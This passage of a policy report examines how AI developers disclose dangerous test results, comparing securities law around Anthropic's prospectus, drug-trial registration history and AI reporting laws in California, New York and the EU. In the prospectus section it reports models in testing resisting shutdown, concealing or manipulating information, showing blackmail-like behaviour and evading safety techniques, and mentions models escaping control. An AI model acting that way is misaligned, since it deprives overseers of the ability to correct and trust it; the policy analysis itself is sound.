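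The offer price limits damages under Section 11. Suppose an investor bought shares at the opening for $111.50 each and sold them at $60 after an undisclosed test result came out. The investor would have lost $51.50 a share but could recover at most $23, the difference between the $83 offer price and the $60 sale price. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall in the share price.

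SEC rules require a prospectus to discuss the main risks of the investment and known trends likely to affect the company's finances. They don't specifically require capability test results, so a company must disclose an alarming result only if it is a material risk or trend, or if the prospectus would be misleading without it. The SEC doesn't verify what the prospectus says. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

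The risk section runs to almost 70,000 words, about 30% of the filing. Direct Message News and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quote several passages on capabilities and safety:

- Concerns exist inside and outside Anthropic that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
- In testing, Anthropic's models have attempted to resist shutdown and to conceal or manipulate information, and have shown "behavior resembling blackmail".
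- Someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon could get "meaningful assistance" from Anthropic's most capable models.
- Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

Anthropic gives no failure rates or test names in the quoted passages. But it avoids Facebook's problem on the second point, because it reports that the behaviour has already happened. On weapons, it uses "could", but its published system cards had already put its models at the lower of its two weapons thresholds, so investors would struggle to argue that the prospectus hid that judgement.

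Commentators objected more to the tone and scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. That is much more definite than "concerns have been raised". A legal claim based on this difference would probably fail, because Amodei's estimate is public and therefore already in the total mix of information.

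The safety campaigner Max Tegmark made an accusation closer to selective disclosure. He said that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about AI that improves itself, while privately boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Yet Mowshowitz found the same business plan in the prospectus, including the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve self-improving AI. The prospectus was public from 26 October.

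Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei the day after the filing. According to *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, she asked whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' capabilities and wanted an answer by 3 November. On 18 November, she wrote on X that the company had failed to answer for the potential threats to Americans' retirement savings and the financial system.

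The law treats financial results and capability tests differently, as a smaller dispute shows. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which were missing from the October filing. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare them to the required standard, and expected them in an amendment. Anthropic later reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion on its offering page. Readers had known that the figure existed, what period it covered and roughly when to expect it, but they have no such expectations about a capability test.

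Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptography findings on 5 December. A shareholder could ask whether the flaws belonged in Anthropic's prospectus only if the company already knew of them when its registration statement took effect, shortly before trading began, because Section 11 applies to the statement as it stood then. The companies have withheld the exact discovery dates, and even an earlier finding may not have been material to a company worth $1.5 trillion.

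### Telling a customer first

Once a company is listed, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") limits who can receive its material nonpublic information before the public does. The SEC adopted the rule in 2000 because companies were giving favoured analysts and large investors advance notice of their earnings. The SEC also worried that analysts would write favourable reports to keep their access. Gyges raises a similar concern about evaluators whose access a developer can revoke.

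The SEC's *Regulation FD* (2000) applies to companies, other than foreign ones, that have registered securities or must file regular reports. If such a company gives material nonpublic information to stockbrokers, investment advisers, funds, or shareholders likely to trade on it, it must also give that information to the public. It must do so simultaneously if the disclosure was intentional. After a mistaken disclosure, it must do so promptly once a senior official learns of the mistake, which means within 24 hours or by the next opening of the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. The eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations, lists the same recipients and exceptions in *General rule regarding selective disclosure* as of July 2026.

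Suppose a listed developer finds that its unreleased model can break into software that many hospitals use. Its chief executive tells a large customer on Monday and plans to tell the public three weeks later. If the news is material, the developer's duty under securities law depends on who the chief executive tells.

| Who hears first | Must the developer tell the public at once? |
|---|---|
| A hospital chain that owns no shares in the developer | No |
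| A hospital chain that owns shares and is likely to trade on the news | Yes |
| A stockbroking firm that uses the developer's models | Yes |
| Any of these, after expressly agreeing to keep the news confidential | No |
| A government agency or a journalist | No |

The SEC's first draft covered disclosures to anyone outside the company. It narrowed the rule after companies and others objected that the draft would interfere with ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers and regulators. The final rule also covers only disclosures by senior officials and by staff who regularly deal with shareholders or market professionals. If a sales engineer told the stockbroking firm the news, the rule wouldn't apply unless a senior official had ordered the disclosure.

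The developer could tell any of these customers first if that customer signed a confidentiality agreement. A customer that then traded on the news could be guilty of insider trading. Telling the hospital chain early may be the responsible choice, since it gives the chain time to protect itself before attackers learn of the flaw. But Regulation FD doesn't require the developer to warn any other hospital, and it would allow the developer to delay telling others even if its only reason were to please its biggest customer.

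Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government early notice of their cryptography findings. This kind of disclosure falls in the last row of the table, so Regulation FD allows it even for a listed company.

The rule places some limits on what a company can tell investors privately. Suppose an analyst asks whether a model is still below the company's danger threshold, three months after the system card reported that it was. SEC staff advise in the *General Rule Regarding Selective Disclosure* that privately confirming an old forecast can convey new information, depending partly on how much time has passed. By the same logic, a private "yes" could be a selective disclosure, because the analyst would learn that three months of further testing had changed nothing.

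Investors can't sue over a breach of Regulation FD alone, so enforcement is up to the SEC. In 2022, AT&T paid $6.25 million to settle an SEC case under the rule. That was a record at the time, but it is a trivial sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

### Private companies and false AI claims

Regulation FD and Section 11 don't apply to a company that has never registered its shares. OpenAI can therefore show a test result to one investor and not to another while it remains private, though law firms were preparing a listing for it in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Rule 10b-5 does apply to private companies, because it covers the sale of any security, including shares sold to a venture fund.

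Being listed doesn't guarantee much disclosure either, because materiality depends on a company's whole business. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been public for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. A test result that delayed a model by six months could be vital to Anthropic's shareholders but much less important to Alphabet's, even if the danger to the public were the same, because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising.

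The SEC has brought several cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. The SEC found that Delphia had advertised AI that used its clients' data to pick investments, although it had no such system, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

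Later cases involved companies that sold AI products. In January 2025, Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice software to drive-through restaurants, settled SEC charges that it had falsely claimed its software removed the need for human order-takers. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors alleged that Albert Saniger, founder of the private shopping company Nate, had raised more than $42 million by describing purchases as automated when contractors were completing them by hand.

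In all these cases, the SEC accused companies of claiming more AI than they had. An investigator can disprove such a claim by finding the people who did the work. To show that a developer understated a dangerous ability, the SEC would first have to learn that the developer had tested for it. Insiders can tell the SEC, but in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the agency that OpenAI's staff agreements discouraged employees from reporting to it.

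### Who can use these rules?

Since *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), only people who bought or sold the securities in question can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5. So a hospital patient harmed in a cyberattack has no claim under the rule, even if the developer's system card was misleading.

The definition of materiality also leaves out most of the harm in a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that does $5 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $5 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. Share prices often move by more than that in a day, so a reasonable investor might ignore the risk. Insurance may not cover the rest of the damage, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance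 industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic has a wider duty than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. But in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue to enforce that duty.

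Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms its products could cause to others. It would explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms that would supply some of the contents, and so has an interest in the proposal.

On 27 October, three House Democrats wrote to Anthropic and four other companies asking for a list, by 11 November, of incidents in which models had escaped control or got past safeguards. They also asked the companies to report future incidents within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. The letter created no new legal duty to report incidents.

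## What happened when drug companies had to register and report their trials?

Securities law compensates only people who traded a company's shares, not patients who took a drug because its maker had published the trials with favorable results and withheld the others. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, so the FDA usually saw the unfavorable results. But doctors relied on medical journals, where many of those results never appeared. Starting in 2004, journal editors, Congress and the FDA made rules to close this gap, and researchers have measured how well the rules worked.

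### Study 329

In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on depressed adolescents. The 275 participants in Study 329 took paroxetine, a placebo or an older drug. Paroxetine did not beat the placebo on either of the two main measures in the trial's plan. In an internal document from 1998, the company warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had not shown the drug to work.

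The 2001 journal article on the trial presented paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) later counted, from company documents that had emerged in litigation, at least 27 measures the researchers had tested. Paroxetine did better than the placebo on four of them, and none of the four was among the eight in the original plan. With that many measures, chance alone can easily produce a favourable result. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company drafted the article, and SmithKline Beecham sent it to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine for uses the FDA had not approved.

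New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in June 2004. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that the suit alleged GSK had suppressed and misreported trial data, creating the false impression that Paxil was safe and effective for depressed children. The complaint covered other trials besides Study 329 and accused GSK of running at least five studies in children and publishing only one.

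GSK denied wrongdoing and settled that August, for $2.5 million according to Sim and Detmer (2005) in *Beyond Trial Registration*. GSK also had to post its trial results online, which probably mattered more than the money. In *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used the postings to analyse paroxetine with what they described as a complete set of the company's trials, published and unpublished.

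The 2004 settlement did not establish that the allegations were true. In 2012, GSK pleaded guilty to illegally promoting Paxil for patients under 18, as part of a $3 billion settlement with the US government that also covered other drugs.

A team that reanalysed Study 329 in 2015 concluded that the trial had not shown the drug to be effective or safe. The team had the case report forms, the detailed records kept on each participant, for 34% of the adolescents. It found that the original researchers had put some harmful events in the wrong category, such as recording what the team considered suicidal behaviour as "mood lability". The original researchers defended their work. Readers could not have settled the dispute from the published article, because it reported the disputed events only under the categories the researchers had chosen.

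### How Turner measured selection

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) measured how common selective publication was by comparing the FDA's files with the journals. The files covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the files included every trial that a company had registered with the FDA to support an application, whether or not a journal later published it.

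| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive against the FDA's view | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials to be positive.

Selection also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's benefit over placebo in standard deviations, so that results from different depression scales could be compared. The average benefit was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by about a third. The gap varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the data, reports that the FDA's figures were lower than the journals' by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41%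 for nefazodone.

All of fluoxetine's trials had been published in journals, so its 10% gap must have come from which analyses the articles reported, not from withheld trials. For bupropion, 67% of the trials had unpublished results.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had not submitted the missing trials or journals had rejected them as dull, but the effect on doctors was the same either way.

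*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of the 30 trials positive. Journals accurately reported all 15 of these and 7 of the other 15. In the older set, journals had reported only about one in ten of the negative or questionable trials in a way that matched the FDA's view.

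The overstatement of the drugs' benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. But the newer drugs also worked less well on average than the older ones, with a benefit of 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. As a share of the benefit in the FDA's data, the overstatement fell only from about 32% to 21%. Thirty trials of one class of drug are too few to show that registration caused the improvement.

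### From the editors' rule to the law

The first effective rule came from journal editors, who had leverage because researchers wanted to publish in their journals. In September 2004, weeks after the GSK settlement, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry. For trials that began recruiting from July 2005, the researchers had to register before the first patient enrolled. Recording a planned study and its main measure before anyone knows the results is called pre-registration.

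The US government had opened such a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of trials in it rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005, around the time the editors' rule took effect. The editors could not fine anyone or put pressure on a company that never meant to publish, and their rule did not require anyone to report results.

Congress required companies to report trial results in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. A detailed rule followed in 2016 and took effect in January 2017. For most trials that the law covers, results are due in the registry within one year of the primary completion date, which is when researchers collect the last data on the main measure. Companies can apply for extra time in some cases, such as when they are still seeking a drug's first approval. They must report both good and bad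 results, whether or not the FDA ever approves the product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

The law exempts phase 1 trials, which are usually the first tests of a drug in people, and small feasibility studies of medical devices. It allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, as Citeline's *The FDA and Trial Results* notes, so a sponsor that reports a year late could in theory be fined $3.65 million. In February 2020, a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials from 2007 to 2017 that the government had treated as exempt.

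Registration and results reporting work alongside the FDA's own access to companies' data. Each deals with a different part of selective disclosure.

| Requirement | What it makes harder | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before the first patient enrols | Hiding that a trial exists; changing its main measure unnoticed | The company never posts the results |
| Results in the registry by a deadline | Withholding and delay | The summary figures depend on how researchers classified events |
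| Regulator's access to the full data | Reframing, because someone else can redo the analysis | The public learns only what the regulator releases |

Registration would have shown outsiders that GSK had run other trials in children, and it would have let readers of the 2001 article check which measures the researchers had planned to use. Neither registration nor summary results would have revealed the disputed cases of "mood lability", because finding those required the original case forms.

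Someone also has to compare the published article with the registry. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter requesting a correction. The researchers who ran those trials had registered them and still reported different measures, in journals that had endorsed a standard against doing so.

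### Did trials become less flattering?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

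The researchers had registered the later trials in advance. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Without registration, a team might have presented that benefit as the main finding, so registration is a plausible explanation for the drop.

Kaplan and Irvin could show only that the two changes happened together. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over the same decades, which made it harder for a new drug to do better, and researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Their dividing line of 2000 also came before the editors' rule and the 2007 law. The trials were publicly funded, though some had company co-sponsors, so they can't show how far drug companies' own reporting changed.

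### Who reports, and who gets punished?

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose deadline under the new rule had passed by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% in total. Drug and device companies complied more often than universities and hospitals.

According to the newest official figure, which the FDA announced in April 2026, 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results in the registry. That is lower than the 36% missing in 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not disclose what period it had examined. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined all the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that trial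 results took more than a year to appear on average. Some of those trials may have had valid extensions or fallen outside the law.

Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who advise on FDA rules, say in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that most reporting lapses they see come from missed deadlines, staff turnover, or confusion over whose job it is to report. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said that "far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", but the lawyers accept only that this may happen in a limited number of cases. Companies have a better reporting record than universities, which supports the lawyers to some extent, because a university usually has less money at stake and so less reason to hide a bad result.

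Results missing from the registry may still be public elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in the registry, but 81% had results in some public form within five years. Results published outside the registry may still have come too late for a patient choosing a treatment in the second year after a trial ended.

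The scope of the law matters as much as compliance with it. In October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that still lacked results more than 13 months after completion. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only four of these broke the US law as the tracking software then applied it. The researchers thought the true number was much higher, because the software did not yet reflect the 2020 court ruling. No British or European law required the universities to post summary results for most of the others.

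Enforcement has been light. The FDA first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, and can then send a formal notice giving the sponsor 30 days to fix the problem or risk a fine. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page still listed eight notices and no fines. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* that the agency sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma.

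The FDA had earlier refused a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines to start imposing fines, citing its discretion, but it agreed to make the pre-notices public (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*). In March 2026 it instead sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Citeline warns that some of these trials probably had valid extensions or results still under review.

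Roughly two-thirds of the trials that are required to report results have done so, even though the FDA has apparently never imposed the fines the law allows. Sponsors may be complying because they take the duty seriously, because journals insist on registration, or because a public entry marked "overdue" is embarrassing. The Bennett Institute at Oxford University runs a tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that names the late sponsors. The Institute says it does this because the FDA does not publicly track compliance.

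### What companies said about their rejections

A drug company also chooses what to disclose when the FDA turns its product down. The FDA explains its reasons in a "complete response letter", which it long treated as confidential. Investors, doctors and patients usually learned of the decision from the company's press release.

Lurie and colleagues (2015), an FDA team with access to both documents, compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' announcements. The announcements covered 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. The FDA asked for a new safety or efficacy trial in 32 letters, and the companies mentioned that request in 19 of those cases.

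Press releases can reasonably leave out minor points about labels or factory paperwork, but companies also left out about 85% of the FDA's concerns about safety and efficacy, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters*. Seven letters reported more deaths among people taking the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

Companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA refused to review their applications. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had made public 16 of 103 such letters, and 35 of all the letters' 644 reasons for refusal.

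The FDA considered publishing its rejection letters in 2010 but dropped the idea after the industry objected. It began publishing them on 10 July 2025, starting with more than 200. The "radical transparency" it announced was modest at first, because these letters concerned drugs it had later approved and most were already public, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*. The agency made a bigger change that September, when it released 89 letters about drugs it had not approved and promised to publish new letters promptly.

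The FDA has had trouble keeping this promise. In April 2026, it paused the releases after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It confirmed the pause in July and then posted 14 more letters within days, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported an apparent second pause. But by 2 December the FDA had posted two letters from November, to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026).

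Publishing the FDA's letters seems to change what companies say. In July 2026, the Swedish company Ascelia Pharma announced that the FDA had declined to approve its liver-imaging drug and wanted more clinical data and documents. Days after the FDA posted its letter to the company, Ascelia issued an "update" with much more detail, PharmaVoice reported. In the letter, the FDA criticised Ascelia for having new readers assess the images after the first group had not found the drug superior, which the agency thought might have introduced bias. Ascelia replied that the new readers had no prior knowledge of the images or results, and that it had discussed the approach with the FDA beforehand.

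Another company, Galderma, had revealed more about its rejection than the published letter did, because the FDA had blacked out most of the letter's details. Redaction is also slow. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner who had favoured publishing the letters, as saying that the obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact them, never the industry's objections.

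### What carries over to AI tests

To apply Turner's method to AI models, researchers would need the missing list of tests and an independent verdict on each one, like the FDA's on each trial. Reporting results only to the government also has limits. The FDA knew how the 74 antidepressant trials had turned out while doctors were reading a much more favorable account. Similarly, a developer that shares its worst results with a government institute may improve the government's decisions, but hospitals and businesses choosing a model would still have only the system card.

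Registration makes the kind of silence Dye analysed less effective, because an empty results page in a public registry is itself a warning. For AI, it is hard to ensure that developers register a test before seeing its result. A large drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, so many people outside the company know about it from the start. An AI developer can run a set of test questions in an afternoon, look at the score, and only then register the test as if it had not yet been run. It can also run the same test on dozens of checkpoints, and a registry of every run would be too long for anyone to read.

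Some AI tests are much closer to drug trials. To find out whether a model helps novices carry out a laboratory protocol, a developer has to recruit volunteers and supervise them for days or weeks. The developer can't easily repeat the trial until it gets a result it likes, and the participants know the trial took place.

A drug stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, whereas a developer may change a model after testing it. Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic released both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, so a one-year deadline would have allowed it to report on Opus 4.6 after many customers had moved to Opus 5.5.

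Drug regulation also depends on the FDA's power to demand a company's evidence for a new drug and to refuse approval if that evidence is inadequate. Turner and Lurie had such good files because of this power, not because of the fines for missing registry results. No US agency has this power over AI models, so a regulator that wanted a complete list of developers' tests would need another way to get it and to check that it was complete.

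The details of a weapons-related AI test, unlike those of an antidepressant trial, may be too dangerous to publish, so an AI registry could usually give only the planned measure and the overall result. Someone would have to decide what to redact, and mistakes would do more harm than they do at the FDA. An FDA official who misses a line may reveal a trade secret, while the same mistake in a report on biological weapons could help an attacker.

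## What do AI reporting laws require now?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish summaries of some test results and to send others to the state. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. No American regulator can block the release of an AI model. The European Union requires more detail than either state, but developers send most of it only to the regulator. All three let developers choose most of the tests.

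### What California requires

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law's fines apply only to large developers.

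| What the developer must provide | Who must do so | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days, with a justification | The public |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | At or before release | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Large developers | At or before release | The public |
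| Summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A test of how well a model hacks on its own therefore falls within the definition, but a test of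 how much it helps a human hacker may not.

A large developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, tests models against them and uses outside assessors. The company can move a threshold after a model has crossed it, but it must publish the new wording and its reasons.

The deadline for the release report addresses the reporting delays of 2025. "Deploying" a model means making it available to third parties, and the only exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. Calling a public release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would therefore not postpone the report on a model above the computing threshold. A system card that contains the required information counts as the report.

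The laws are weaker for updated models. An updated model needs a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" it, and the developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

The law is also much looser about content than about timing. Large developers must summarise only the assessments they conducted under their frameworks, and the law doesn't define a summary. The invented developer whose model doubled novices' success on a weapons protocol would have to summarise that result if its framework called for the trial, though perhaps in only one sentence. If its researchers ran the trial as a side project, the law doesn't clearly require the developer to mention it.

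SB 53 offers some protection here by forbidding frontier developers to lie or materially mislead people about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models. Writing only that the model "performs below expert level" could break this rule, because it leaves out the doubling. Unlike the securities rules, the ban applies even if nobody has bought shares. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

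Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the published and full versions. But a result that the developer never put in the summary isn't a redaction, so this rule doesn't require the developer to explain its absence or preserve it.

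### Internal models and the people who test them

Unlike most earlier voluntary promises, SB 53 covers models that a developer uses internally. A developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define how much use is extensive. The reporting duty applies to "any assessment" rather than a set list of tests.

The state receives these summaries in confidence, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them. If the anonymous employees who described hard-to-contain models at Anthropic and OpenAI are right, the state would expect the summaries to mention those models. SB 53 does not expressly allow the Office of Emergency Services to demand the full assessment behind a summary.

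The public knows some things about internal models only because companies volunteered them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models, which measure how well the models predict text before later training. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published them in response to a similar release by OpenAI. The charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on a combined measure of capability. Such a score can't replace a danger test, but it gives outsiders a rough idea of how far ahead of public models the internal ones are.

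Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop a "covered employee" from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous internal reports, update whoever made a report every month and normally inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done so anyway.

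Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a narrow definition that is part of what Winshell criticised. An engineer on a coding product who sees an alarming result is not protected under this chapter, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of SB 53. SB 53 does not give the engineer or a safety tester a right to take the result to a newspaper.

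Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on severity. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes. The fine alone is too small to deter a company of that size, and a public lawsuit from the attorney general would probably deter it more.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Companies have no duties under the act yet because it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

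Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and send incident reports to the state.

New York sets stricter incident deadlines than California but requires less independent checking. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and that the final law dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The law firm Davis Polk writes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The law also gives officials rulemaking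 authority, so they may be able to settle some questions that California's text leaves open.

Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models for a much fuller report than California does. Developers are to send it to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. They can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

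The code requires developers to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. This keeps a company from showing the office only the answers that make its model look harmless. The company could still leave out an entire test, although hiding a relevant one would be hard to reconcile with its other promises under the code.

The public gets much less information than regulators do. Developers publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The code also requires developers to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but those reports go to regulators. The regulator could therefore know about a bad result that customers don't know about, as with the antidepressant trials.

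The code leaves fewer choices to the developer than either state law, as this comparison shows.

| What the developer decides | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run | Yes, through its own framework | Much as in California | Partly; tests must be at least state of the art |
| Which versions to test | Yes | Much as in California | Partly; the report must describe the versions on the market |
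| How many attempts to allow | Yes | Much as in California | Partly; no fixed number, but the effort should match what likely attackers could do |
| What counts as a summary | Yes, unless it is misleading | Much as in California | Yes for the public version; the AI Office gets the full report |
| When internal use triggers a report | Partly; every three months or on its own reasonable schedule | Much as in California | Partly; the full report is due when the model goes on the market |

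The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

### Does the computing threshold miss the best models?

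California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was meant to identify the most advanced models. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less computing power than this. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that some of these models had advanced the frontier.

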